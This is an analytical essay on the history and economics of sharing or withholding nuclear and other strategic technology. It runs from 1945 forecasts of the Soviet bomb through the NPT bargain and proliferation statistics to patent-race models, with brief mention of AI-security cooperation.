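Groves had asked American industrialists how quickly the Russians could copy their plants. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, quotes a DuPont official who recalled that workers at an ammonia plant in Moscow had let the machinery "pound itself to death". Many physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and had a higher opinion of them. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, compares the resulting forecasts. The table lists some of these forecasts alongside those of the Franck committee, Stimson's advisers and DuPont's president.

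| Who, and when | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Franck committee, June 1945 | 3 or 4 years to overcome the American head start, 8 to 10 to draw even |
| Walter Carpenter of DuPont, June 1945 | At least 4 or 5 years for a plutonium plant, with the basic plans in hand |
| Stimson's advisers, September 1945 | 4 to 20 years |
| Groves, September to November 1945 | First about 10 years, then 5 to 20, then 15 to 20 |
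| Szilard, October 1945 | 6 years |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, 1946 | 5 years |
| CIA, September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. People with more access to secrets had generally predicted that it would take longer, and their predictions were less accurate. Groves, for instance, knew that an Anglo-American trust he controlled had secured 97 percent of the world's known uranium.

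The physicists did not necessarily understand the problem better than Groves. Gordin thinks Groves was right that a shortage of uranium and a ruined industry would slow the Soviet programme. But Groves missed how much Stalin would sacrifice to overcome them. His forecast was mostly about Soviet ability, and it went wrong because effort depends on what a country stands to gain and what it fears. Stimson had at least asked what would happen to Soviet effort, although he could not quantify it.

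### The Smyth Report

By the time ministers argued about whether to give away the secret, the army had already published part of it. On 12 August 1945, three days after Nagasaki, the War Department released an account of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. Time's *Science* later said that the account "told how to go about making an atomic bomb", which overstates what it revealed.

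Smyth explained the physics of fission and described how the project had separated uranium and made plutonium in graphite reactors. He left out nearly everything about the bomb itself, including implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb to squeeze plutonium with explosives. He also withheld the working details of the plants, such as the material of the porous barriers that separated uranium gas at Oak Ridge.

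Smyth wrote that citizens could decide policy wisely only if they were informed. Groves's reason for publishing the report was more practical. He wanted to make most of the information easier to keep secret by releasing a little of it. Thousands of scientists were about to go back to universities, where they would talk. With the report published, they could discuss what was in it, but anyone who went further risked prosecution under the Espionage Act.

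A Russian translation of the Smyth Report came out in 1946 in some 30,000 copies. Soviet readers could learn from it which methods had worked at full scale, and so where not to waste effort. Soviet intelligence already had much of this information, but only a few people were allowed to see the spies' reports. Anyone could read the book, so it could help engineers who never saw those reports.

One deletion backfired. The first printing mentioned that fission products could poison a reactor by absorbing neutrons, a problem that had briefly shut down the first large plutonium reactor at Hanford. The next edition left this out. The Soviet translators noticed the deletion, which gave them a strong hint that the passage was important, and put it back.

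Nobody has a good measure of how much time the report saved. It probably saved less than the spies did, because it contained no designs. It shows that sharing some information while withholding the rest was an option in 1945.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal plan

In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy. To prepare for it, the State Department appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, which set up a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company. Oppenheimer was the board's only physicist.

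*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) argued that a ban on atomic weapons enforced only by inspectors would be weak. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so an inspector would have to judge what its owners intended. The report proposed taking such plants out of governments' hands.

An Atomic Development Authority, run by an international staff, would own the uranium mines and the plants that made fissile material, and would eventually take over all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could keep the safer work, such as medical tracers, small research reactors and power stations running on "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would dilute so that it couldn't be used in bombs without further processing. If a government then mined or enriched uranium on its own, that alone would be proof that it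 had broken the agreement.

The board acknowledged that the Authority could not defend its plants against the countries they stood in. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among the nations. If one country seized those on its soil, the seizure would be an unmistakable warning to the others, which would have similar plants of their own and so be about equally close to a bomb. The seizing country would need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war.

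This plan required much more technical sharing than Stimson's, but in stages. The United States would first disclose enough theory for the other governments to understand the proposal. It would share most of the remaining science once the Authority existed, industrial know-how when the Authority took over production, and how to build the bomb last.

In his covering letter to the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Acheson (1946) estimated that the first stage might save as much as one year for a country otherwise able to build a bomb in five. Groves also signed the letter. By the earlier formula, sharing would then delay a Soviet bomb only if the offer slowed the Soviet programme by more than a fifth. The estimate makes Stimson's gamble look quite reasonable, provided the offer had a real chance of calming Soviet leaders.

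### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He kept the international Authority but added swift punishment for violations and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. America would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls and penalties were in force.

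The clause on the veto did more harm than good. If a great power seized atomic plants, punishing it would mean war, and other countries could decide to fight with or without a United Nations vote. This was why the Lilienthal board had relied on the warning that a seizure would give. But the Soviet Union was usually outvoted at the United Nations, and the veto was its main protection.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Governments would first sign a ban on making, keeping or using atomic weapons, and destroy all existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect. They would work out controls afterwards. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy. In December the commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the talks produced no agreement.

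A small invented example shows why the order mattered so much. Suppose each government values a completed agreement at 10 units, and would lose 20 if it made its concessions first and the other then broke off. If p is the probability that the other side keeps its word, going first is worthwhile only if

10p > 20(1 − p),

which means p must be above two thirds. Two governments could both want the agreement, each trust the other with a probability of one half, and both refuse to start. If they could split the concessions into five equal steps and stop as soon as the other side cheated, the first step would put only 4 units at risk. A p of 29 percent would then be enough.

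The American plan was divided into stages, but the early ones required much more of the Soviet Union than of the United States. The Authority would first survey and control uranium, so foreigners would travel through the Soviet Union and locate its mines. The Soviet Union could not take back that information if the deal collapsed, and secrecy about its territory was much of its protection against American bombers. Meanwhile, the United States would share some theoretical knowledge but keep its plants and bombs until a later stage.

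The Lilienthal board assured Americans that if the plan failed during the transition, their country "will at all times be in a favorable position". Soviet officials could read the same assurance as a reason to refuse. Gromyko's plan put the United States at risk instead, because it would lose its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

A fairer sequence might have halted American bomb production when the first uranium surveys began. Stimson had proposed such a halt in 1945, and the Acheson committee deliberately left its date open. The halt probably would not have been enough to win Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union also objected to an Authority with a Western majority owning part of its industry, and reordering the steps would not have changed that.

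### What the spies supplied

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, came to the United States with the British team in 1943 and moved to Los Alamos the next year. In June 1945 he gave his Soviet contact a description of the plutonium bomb, including its main dimensions. Theodore Hall, a young American at the laboratory, separately passed on information about the same design. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, because Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the programme, wanted a design he knew would work.

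David Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet bomb, estimated that without the spies the Soviet Union could still have built one by 1951 or 1952. By his estimate, the spies saved about two years, perhaps three, though others have credited them with less. The best clue is that Soviet designers tested a lighter bomb of their own in September 1951. Gordin's article gives its yield as 38 kilotons, nearly twice that of the copy.

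The saving is hard to pin down because a bomb needs both a design and a supply of plutonium. If the design is ready at time D and the plutonium at time M, the earliest test is at the later of the two:

T = max(D, M).

The first Soviet production reactor started in June 1948 and took until about the middle of 1949 to make enough plutonium for one bomb. A stolen design therefore saved time only if Soviet designers would otherwise have finished their own after that. They tested their own design in 1951, but they would have started work on it earlier if they had not had a copy to work on, so that date may exaggerate how late they would have been. But spying also helped them get the plutonium sooner, because early intelligence reports had pointed Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director, towards it.

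Uranium was at least as important. Gordin judges that Groves's control of the known ore significantly hampered the Soviet project. Soviet teams found over a hundred tons of uranium compounds in Germany in 1945, and Kurchatov later estimated that this saved about a year. That one find may have saved half as much time as all Soviet espionage.

In 1948 Groves told the public that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within a decade even if America had sent them the "complete blueprints" at the end of the war. The Soviets built one in four years with much less information. Houghton points out that Groves had assumed they would build the bomb exactly as the Americans had.

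### Britain is cut off

The United States also kept atomic secrets from Britain, its ally. British scientists had helped to start the project, and in the agreement of September 1944 Roosevelt had promised Churchill that full collaboration would continue after the war until both sides agreed to end it. By the spring of 1946 the two governments were arguing over what "full and effective cooperation" meant. In August Truman signed the McMahon Act, which put atomic energy under civilian control and barred sharing restricted information with any other country. Many congressmen who voted for it had never heard of the promise to Britain.

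The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952. This took over five and a half years, longer than the Soviet Union needed after Hiroshima, even though some British designers had worked at Los Alamos and had tacit knowledge that the Soviets lacked. Britain was short of money and was unwilling to impose the economic sacrifices that Stalin did.

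The cut-off seems to have delayed Britain, but it also strengthened the British wish for independence, because ministers had seen how quickly the United States could abandon a promise. In 1949 the two countries discussed combining their programmes, with Britain relying partly on bombs made in America, but Fuchs's confession early in 1950 ended the talks. Britain might well have wanted its own weapon anyway, for status. Still, the American refusal to share knowledge helped to create another separate bomb programme, and that knowledge had already reached the Soviet Union, a less friendly rival.

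### Would an open offer have slowed Stalin?

Nobody made the offers that Bohr and Stimson proposed, so the case cannot show whether openness would have worked. Stimson's and Baruch's proposals also came late. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee under Beria with almost unlimited resources to build a bomb. That was three weeks before Stimson's memorandum and nearly ten months before Baruch's speech, so both plans would have had to stop a programme that was already running at full speed.

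In September 1944 Kurchatov was still pleading for support for the Soviet bomb project. A year later he had as much as the country could give him. The intelligence had improved in between, with Fuchs's description of the bomb, but Stalin had known for years that the American project existed. The biggest change was that he had seen the bomb used by a country that had not confided in him. This fits the Franck committee's prediction that a race would begin by the morning after the bomb was first demonstrated. It is weaker evidence for Bohr's case for approaching the Soviets early, because even if Hiroshima alarmed Stalin, he might have treated an earlier offer as useful news and built the bomb anyway.

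The American programme is another test, because the Americans eventually learned the truth about their rival. In November 1944 an intelligence mission in Strasbourg found German papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Groves knew this and did not slow the programme down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos soon after the discovery because his reason for being there had gone, but almost everyone else stayed. Many had not heard the news, and Franck and his colleagues in Chicago wrote that they had lived in apprehension of the Germans "to the last day of the European war".

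Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing to promote the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to make one. His remark is good evidence that fear of an overestimated rival helped to start the race. It is weaker evidence that the truth would have stopped the race, since his 1939 letter had led to little more than a slow committee. By late 1944 the project had a huge budget, and the United States still had a war with Japan to win and a future rival in the Soviet Union. If reliable news about Germany could have prevented the American bomb, it would have had to arrive before the factories were built.

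## 1953 to the present: civilian nuclear technology offered in exchange for restraint

American secrecy had not stopped the Soviet Union or Britain from building atomic bombs. On 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a different policy to the United Nations in a speech now known as "Atoms for Peace". Countries with nuclear materials would give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would supply it to other countries for medicine, farming and electric power.

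Congress loosened the McMahon Act in 1954 to allow cooperation with other countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but it never became the uranium bank Eisenhower had described. The United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and other suppliers dealt with recipients directly, and the agency's main job became inspection. Governments would own nuclear plants and inspectors would monitor the plants, an arrangement the Acheson-Lilienthal plan had rejected as too weak.

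### The bargain

The recipient of a reactor promised to use it only for peaceful purposes and usually agreed to inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made this a general rule. Members that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promised not to help others get one. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA inspection of their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members agreed to exchange equipment and knowledge as fully as possible.

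Inspection is largely bookkeeping. Inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. They aim to notice the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, about enough for a first bomb, before a government could turn it into a weapon. They have no power to stop a government that decides to build one.

This bargain shares technology as well as benefits, so it saves a would-be weapons state some work. It delays a bomb only if the risk of detection, or of losing foreign fuel, reduces the state's effort by more than the technology saves. American officials saw that supplying fuel and equipment would give them leverage. Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, quotes a 1957 National Security Council report which argued that American leadership in peaceful nuclear technology would make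 other countries more willing to accept safeguards. The Soviet Union controlled its clients' programmes in much the same way.

The weak point of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is that plants for making reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, as the Lilienthal board saw in 1946. This applies to both enrichment plants and reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel, and Article IV does not exclude either. A member can also leave the treaty with three months' notice and keep what its engineers have learned, as North Korea did in 2003.

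The United States therefore added conditions of its own. According to New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy*, American law requires partners to get consent before they enrich or reprocess American-supplied material. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the main suppliers to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that did not already have it. The suppliers could not agree, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), and the Obama administration instead sought restrictions country by country.

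### India's research reactor

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a 40-megawatt research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water for it. The reactor, called CIRUS, started up near Bombay in 1960. India promised to use it for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier secured a right to inspect it.

India made some of the fuel itself. By the mid-1960s it also had a reprocessing plant nearby, which used a chemical process that the United States had made public. A reactor like CIRUS makes roughly 1 gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces over a day. If it runs at full power 65 percent of the time, it makes about

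40 × 365 × 0.65 ≈ 9,500 grams

a year. India's first nuclear device needed about 6 kilograms.

India had lost a border war with China in 1962, and China tested a bomb two years later. Indian scientists began studying nuclear explosives soon afterwards, and on 18 May 1974 they exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert. The government called it a peaceful explosion and denied that it had broken any promise. The description had some basis, because the United States had spent years promoting nuclear explosives for digging canals and harbours. But Canada had told India in 1971 that it would not accept the use of the reactor it had supplied to make such explosives.

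CIRUS probably saved India several years. Indian engineers did not finish a large research reactor of their own, Dhruva, until 1985, though they would presumably have started sooner if Canada had refused to supply CIRUS. The case shows that civilian help can supply the material for a bomb. It is weaker evidence against the treaty's bargain, because India never joined the treaty and nobody inspected CIRUS.

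Suppliers responded by tightening the terms. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporters founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which asked for IAEA safeguards on what its members sold. In 1978 the United States began requiring safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied, and the group did the same in 1992. Dalton (2026) describes how the United States built these restraints, often in cooperation with the Soviet Union, and names Israel, India and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, as notable exceptions to their success.

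### The Soviet Union helps China, then stops

The Soviet Union went much further for an ally, promising China a sample atomic bomb and the technical data to go with it in October 1957. According to *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009), between 1958 and 1960 the Soviet Union supplied key parts for a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou and a plutonium plant at Jiuquan, and trained Chinese technicians. It did this partly because it feared an American attack on China after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 and wanted China to be able to deter one.

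But Soviet leaders were also growing uneasy about Mao Zedong's apparent willingness to risk nuclear war. On 20 June 1959 they told China that it would not get the sample bomb or the data, citing their test-ban negotiations with the West. They recalled their advisers in the summer of 1960. China continued alone and tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964.

The withdrawal came too late to delay China's first bomb by much. The bomb used uranium from the Lanzhou plant, which did not produce weapons-grade material until January 1964. A design was no use until the material was ready, as with the first Soviet bomb, so a Soviet design could have brought the test forward by nine months at most. The departure of the advisers probably caused a longer delay, because it slowed work on the plant.

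The broken promise also gave China a new reason to hurry. Chinese officials named the bomb project "596" after the date of the Soviet letter, June 1959. Soviet leaders had handed over much of the scarcest technology and then lost most of their influence over how China would use it. They might have done better to refuse at the start, or to keep helping in exchange for some control, though Mao would probably have rejected those terms.

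### What the statistics can settle

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they faced security threats. India fits this pattern well. Fuhrmann concluded that even seemingly innocuous help, such as training scientists, raises the risk of proliferation.

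Kroenig studied a narrower category, "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with enrichment, reprocessing or bomb design. He also found that recipients were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. But of the nine countries that acquired them between 1945 and 2000, only China, Israel and Pakistan had such help, so it was not essential. By this definition, India did without it. His best example of the effect of sensitive assistance is Israel, which had only a small research reactor in 1958. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design and let Israelis observe French tests. By 1967 Israel could assemble a bomb.

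The IAEA itself gives technical help, and Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined its effects in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). According to Miller's summary, they found that countries were more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons if the agency had helped them with the fuel cycle, which includes making reactor fuel and dealing with it after use.

Miller disagrees about power stations. For each year from 1954 to 2000, he recorded whether each country had a power reactor running or under construction and whether it began a weapons programme the next year. He also compared countries that were already seeking weapons.

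| Miller's measure | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| American intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Years of a weapons programme in which the United States imposed sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

The large difference in the first row comes from only 15 new weapons programmes, four of them in countries with an energy programme. When Miller counts only reactors already running, the order reverses, with 0.17 percent for countries that had one and 0.25 percent for the rest. After he controls for wealth and industrial capacity, the odds of starting a weapons programme are 40 percent higher for countries with an energy programme, which is not statistically distinguishable from no effect. Industrial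 capacity multiplies the odds by about seven.

With so few cases, Miller can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The acquisition figures are just as uncertain. A foreign consortium briefly worked on building a power station in North Korea, and if that counts as an energy programme, the success rates become 50 percent with a programme and 28.5 percent without.

Miller and Fuhrmann also measure different things. Fuhrmann's data include more than twenty countries that signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Miller leaves out research reactors, including CIRUS, the one that supplied India's plutonium. His result is reassuring about power stations under inspection, but it doesn't show whether another reactor like CIRUS would be safe.

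Selection complicates all these studies, because states that want weapons also seek civilian help. Suppose that 10 of 100 countries want a bomb, that 8 of those 10 get civilian help, along with 27 of the other 90, and that the help changes nobody's plans. Among the 35 recipients, 8 countries, or 23 percent, will then start a weapons programme. Among the 65 others, only 2 will, or 3 percent. A researcher comparing the two groups would find recipients about seven times as likely to seek a bomb, although the help had no effect.

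Interest in a bomb can lead a country to build reactors, as it did in Sweden, which set up its energy programme in the 1940s partly to prepare for a weapons programme. Fuhrmann, in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, found that suppliers chose partners for strategic reasons, with very little sign that worries about proliferation guided civilian exports. These choices can also link reactors to weapons programmes, because a threatened ally may want both a reactor and a bomb.

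Selection can also make nuclear assistance look safer than it is. The Soviet Union and China both refused to give Egypt sensitive help, and if suppliers usually turn away the customers they trust least, the countries that do receive help will be the ones that seemed less risky to begin with. Statisticians can adjust for wealth, alliances and past conflicts, but not for a leader's private intentions.

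For this reason Miller's case studies are at least as useful as his regressions. Sweden switched to a type of power reactor that needed American enriched uranium, and later found that it could not build weapons without wrecking its energy plans. In 1977 Taiwanese officials discussed American demands over their nuclear programme. Most said Taiwan had to accept them, because it would soon get half its electricity from nuclear power and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced a similar threat, and both governments gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

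But all three were friendly with the United States, and Taiwan and South Korea also risked losing American military protection. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, considers efforts against proliferation relatively successful so far and credits security guarantees as well as treaties, but sees new reasons to doubt that the success will last. Governments have also used force. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear programme, carrying out what the Belfer Center (2025) at Harvard describes as long-standing threats. It is therefore hard to say how much the offer of civilian technology contributed to the record.

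### What refusal can achieve

Suppliers can still delay a weapons programme by refusing to help, but the length of the delay depends on what the programme lacks. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers and found that they relied heavily on judgement even with the best computer models. Designers learned from tests and older colleagues how far to trust a calculation. MacKenzie and Spinardi also noted that later bomb programmes usually took longer than the American one, even though their scientists knew from the start that a bomb would work.

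That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because most programmes spent much of the time building plants to make plutonium or enriched uranium. Making a simple bomb also takes less judgement than making a compact warhead. The United States was confident enough in the Hiroshima design to use it without a test.

Kroenig thinks help from abroad matters partly because it can transfer tacit knowledge. When China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was working. This complicates Dennis's view that Chinese help did little to speed up the Pakistani bomb. Blueprints alone may have been of little use, but Pakistan also had the technicians' help.

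Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer, is much less confident that suppliers can withhold enrichment. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), which Miller cites, he argues that a country with fairly modest technical skills could build its own gas centrifuges. Gas centrifuges are fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter uranium atoms, which bombs need, from the heavier ones. Kemp says most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected.

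Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, takes about 5,000 of them. If a simple centrifuge does one unit a year, 5,000 centrifuges can make that much uranium in a year. They fit in an ordinary industrial building and give off little heat for a satellite to detect.

Iraq's experience counts partly against Kemp. Between 1981 and 1991 Iraq tried centrifuges and several other methods, spent billions of dollars and never made enough material for a bomb. Kroenig notes that inexperienced engineers often struggle to keep a centrifuge's cylinders, which spin at about 300 metres a second, from crashing. Libya bought centrifuge technology from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's network but still had no working plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. But Iraq got further than American intelligence realised. In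 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme there and thought Iraq would need a foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor, to get a bomb by the 1990s.

If Kemp is even roughly right, refusing to sell power reactors does little to stop a determined government from building a weapon and may push it towards a secret plant. A country that buys power reactors is subject to inspections and risks losing its foreign suppliers and fuel if it pursues a weapon. This is a good argument for the civilian bargain, so long as the bargain excludes enrichment and reprocessing.

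### Helping rivals to lock up their weapons

Sharing safety technology raises a different problem, because the recipient already has the bomb. In 1962 the United States began fitting its weapons in Europe with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code. That December a Pentagon official described the idea in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would copy it. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, and describing a coded lock revealed very little about how to build a warhead.

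In the 1990s American laboratories helped Russia guard its nuclear materials, and American and Russian scientists worked at each other's sites. But the Clinton administration turned down a Chinese request for the locks. After 2001 the United States gave Pakistan training and equipment to protect its nuclear sites, but not the locks. American officials worried about revealing details of their own weapons and about breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state. Pakistani officials also feared that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable their bombs.

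The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares American dealings with these four countries in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He argues that successful sharing depends largely on how complicated the technology is, and that a shared interest in safety is not enough. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech, but a complex system has to fit the recipient's own weapons, so engineers from both sides must work together closely and risk giving away secrets. They are more likely to manage this if they already trust each other from less sensitive work.

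This explains the contrast between Russia and China fairly well, though politics clearly mattered too. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China came late to nuclear science, power and security and was eager to learn. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began exchanges in the mid-1990s, but these collapsed within a few years amid American accusations of Chinese spying. The two governments opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. By July 2026, official engagement had broken down and only unofficial talks among experts continued there, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear security.

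RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats the locks as a precedent for AI but cautions that technical help to make Chinese AI safer might also make it more capable. It suggests that sharing methods of managing risk and reporting incidents may therefore be wiser.

Another objection is that governments may deploy safer weapons more freely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon kept ready for use has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accidental or unauthorised explosion. A lock reduces this to 1 in 10,000, but a weapon stored in pieces has a chance of only 1 in 100,000. If a government already keeps its weapons ready, locks make them ten times safer. But if it starts assembling weapons it used to store in pieces because it can now lock them, each one becomes ten times more likely to explode by accident or without authorisation.

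In 2001, Pakistan was widely thought to keep its warheads apart from its missiles, so the objection was serious there. Although it was refused the locks, Pakistan said it had developed its own code locks, and in 2011 it tested a short-range nuclear missile meant for the battlefield.

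## 1962 to the present: economic models of why inventors disclose or conceal

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that a buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". Someone who sells an idea therefore has nothing left to withhold once the buyer has heard it, whereas a government that sells a reactor can still withhold the fuel.

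A cautious buyer might offer the average value of similar past ideas, but that underpays the inventors with the best ones. The inventor also can't sell to many customers, because the first can copy the information cheaply and resell it. His remaining option is to use the idea himself, which may not earn him much if others could exploit it better. Even then, some of the information leaks out, because using an idea reveals part of it and employees change jobs.

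Arrow also argued that society gains most from an existing discovery if everyone can use it free of charge, because copying it costs almost nothing. But then nobody would earn anything by making discoveries, since a firm profits from an invention only by restricting its use.

To get a patent, an inventor publishes how the invention works, and in return the government forbids others to use it without permission for a limited time. *The Reward and Contract Theories of Patents* (Klein, 2021) distinguishes two justifications for patents. In the reward theory, patents encourage people to invent, while in the contract theory, the government grants them in exchange for disclosure.

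An inventor with a patent can explain the idea to a buyer and still demand payment for its use. Arrow doubted that patent law could protect much information this way. If one inventor's tests show that a metal resists heat, a second inventor may be inspired to test related metals. He is using the first inventor's information, but it is hard to imagine a patent law that would make him pay for it. A patent holder also cannot collect damages in court from a foreign weapons programme that uses the idea.

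### Why firms often prefer secrecy

Firms often keep inventions secret even when they could patent them. *Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) cites a survey in which American firms rated secrecy above patents for profiting from inventions. It also cites a study of 48 innovations in which rivals imitated 60 percent of the patented successes within four years.

*Patents as Information Transfer Mechanisms* (Horstmann, MacDonald and Slivinski, 1985) explains patenting decisions in terms of what a patent reveals about the market. In the model, the inventor knows better than its competitor how profitable imitation would be. If firms patented every invention worth copying and no others, competitors would know that any patented invention was worth copying. Firms therefore patent only some of their inventions, and competitors stay out when they see a patent and imitate when they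 don't.

In Anton and Yao's model, an inventor chooses how much to reveal as well as whether to patent. The inventor has found a cheaper way to make a product, but its competitor does not know how much cheaper. Revealing part of the method proves that the inventor's costs are low, so the competitor produces less, but it also lowers the competitor's costs. If the inventor has a patent and the competitor copies the method anyway, the competitor can expect to pay a fraction of its revenue in damages.

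To illustrate their formulas, suppose the old method costs $60 a unit, nobody would pay more than $100, and expected damages are 10 percent of the copier's revenue.

| Inventor's new cost | Patent? | What the competitor learns |
|---|---|---|
| $57 | Yes | The whole method, but it does not copy |
| $45 | Yes | Enough to produce at about $50, and it copies |
| $20 | No | Enough to produce at about $54 |

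The competitor does not copy the smallest invention, because saving $3 a unit is not worth the damages. It copies the middle one, and the damages work like a licence fee. The inventor with the largest invention forgoes a patent and reveals less than the inventor with the middle one, because its cost advantage is worth more than any damages it might collect. As expected damages fall towards zero, the inventor reveals less, and eventually nothing.

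This model's main prediction is that where the law gives little protection, inventors will share minor advances more readily than major ones. That is plausible for both manufacturing improvements and weapons, though the model suits manufacturing better. There is also some evidence that firms treat patents and secrecy as alternatives. American states strengthened the protection of trade secrets by adopting the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. *Secrecy and Patents* associates adoption with 38.6 percent fewer patents after one year and smaller effects later. The effect was larger for companies that spent more on research and earned higher margins.

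### Patent races

Economists began to model races for a single patent in the late 1970s. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, gave each firm a constant hazard rate of success, which it buys by investing in research at the start. If a firm has hazard rate h and its rivals together have R, it wins with probability h/(h + R). Ignoring discounting, a firm that invests x to compete for a prize V expects to gain

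Vh/(h + R) − x.

Adding rivals makes each firm invest less in Loury's model, because its money is less likely to win the prize, although the discovery still comes sooner. Lee and Wilde (1980) changed one assumption and reversed the result for effort. In their version the firm pays x every year until somebody wins, so it expects to gain

(Vh − x)/(h + R).

When firms' main cost is salaries, more rivals make each firm spend at a higher rate, because the race is shorter and the spending doesn't have to last as long. Sharing that helps a rival go faster could therefore make a firm speed up. If the firm's main cost is building a plant, the same help could make it slow down.

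In both models, firms choose their effort once and never learn how the others are doing. In later models, firms can watch each other. Fudenberg and colleagues (1983) found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a small lead can make the follower give up, if the leader can see an attempt to catch up and respond in time. The follower keeps going if it has a chance of jumping ahead before the leader notices. Harris and Vickers (1987) found in *Racing with Uncertainty* that the leader generally works harder than the follower, and that competition is most intense when the firms are close.

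Sharing a technology can therefore make both sides work harder if it lets a rival catch up. Gan's model of three AI laboratories gave the opposite result, but in that model the laboratories keep publishing everything, so none can get ahead. When a technology is shared only once, the rivals are level but can still compete for the prize.

### A two-step race

Suppose two firms are racing to complete two steps. Each step has a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, so a firm working alone takes two years on average to complete it. The leader has finished step one and the rival has not. The first to finish step two takes the whole prize.

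If the leader conceals its result, each firm has a rate of 0.5 for its next success. The next success by either of them therefore comes after 1/(0.5 + 0.5), or one year on average, and is equally likely to come from either firm. If it comes from the leader, the race is over. If it comes from the rival, the firms are level and each has an even chance. The leader's probability of winning is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

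The technology takes one year on average if the leader has the next success and two years if the rival does. Each is equally likely, so the overall average is 1.5 years.

If the leader shares step one, each firm completes step two at a rate of 0.5 per year. The leader wins with probability 0.5, and the technology arrives after one year on average.

Sharing lowers the leader's chance of winning from 0.75 to 0.5, so its expected winnings fall by a quarter of the prize and the rival's rise by the same amount. If the firms care only about the prize and ignore discounting, a quarter of the prize is the only price for sharing that both would accept.

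Running costs make a deal possible. Suppose the prize is worth $100 million and each firm spends $10 million a year. Sharing ends the race half a year sooner, which saves each firm $5 million. The leader would now accept anything above $20 million for step one, and the rival would pay up to $30 million. They still face Arrow's problem, because the rival will want to see step one before paying for it.

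If the technology is a weapon, the same sale brings the danger half a year sooner and doubles the rival's chance of having the weapon first.

### Announcing success to make a rival quit

The leader could also prove that it has finished step one without revealing how. Whether this drives the rival out depends on the size of the prize. A rival one step behind has a 25 percent chance of winning and can expect to pay running costs for 1.5 years. If the prize is V and each firm spends k a year, it should stay only if

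0.25V > 1.5k,

which means that the prize must exceed six years' running costs. In a level race, where the rival has an even chance and expects to pay for one year, two years' costs are enough.

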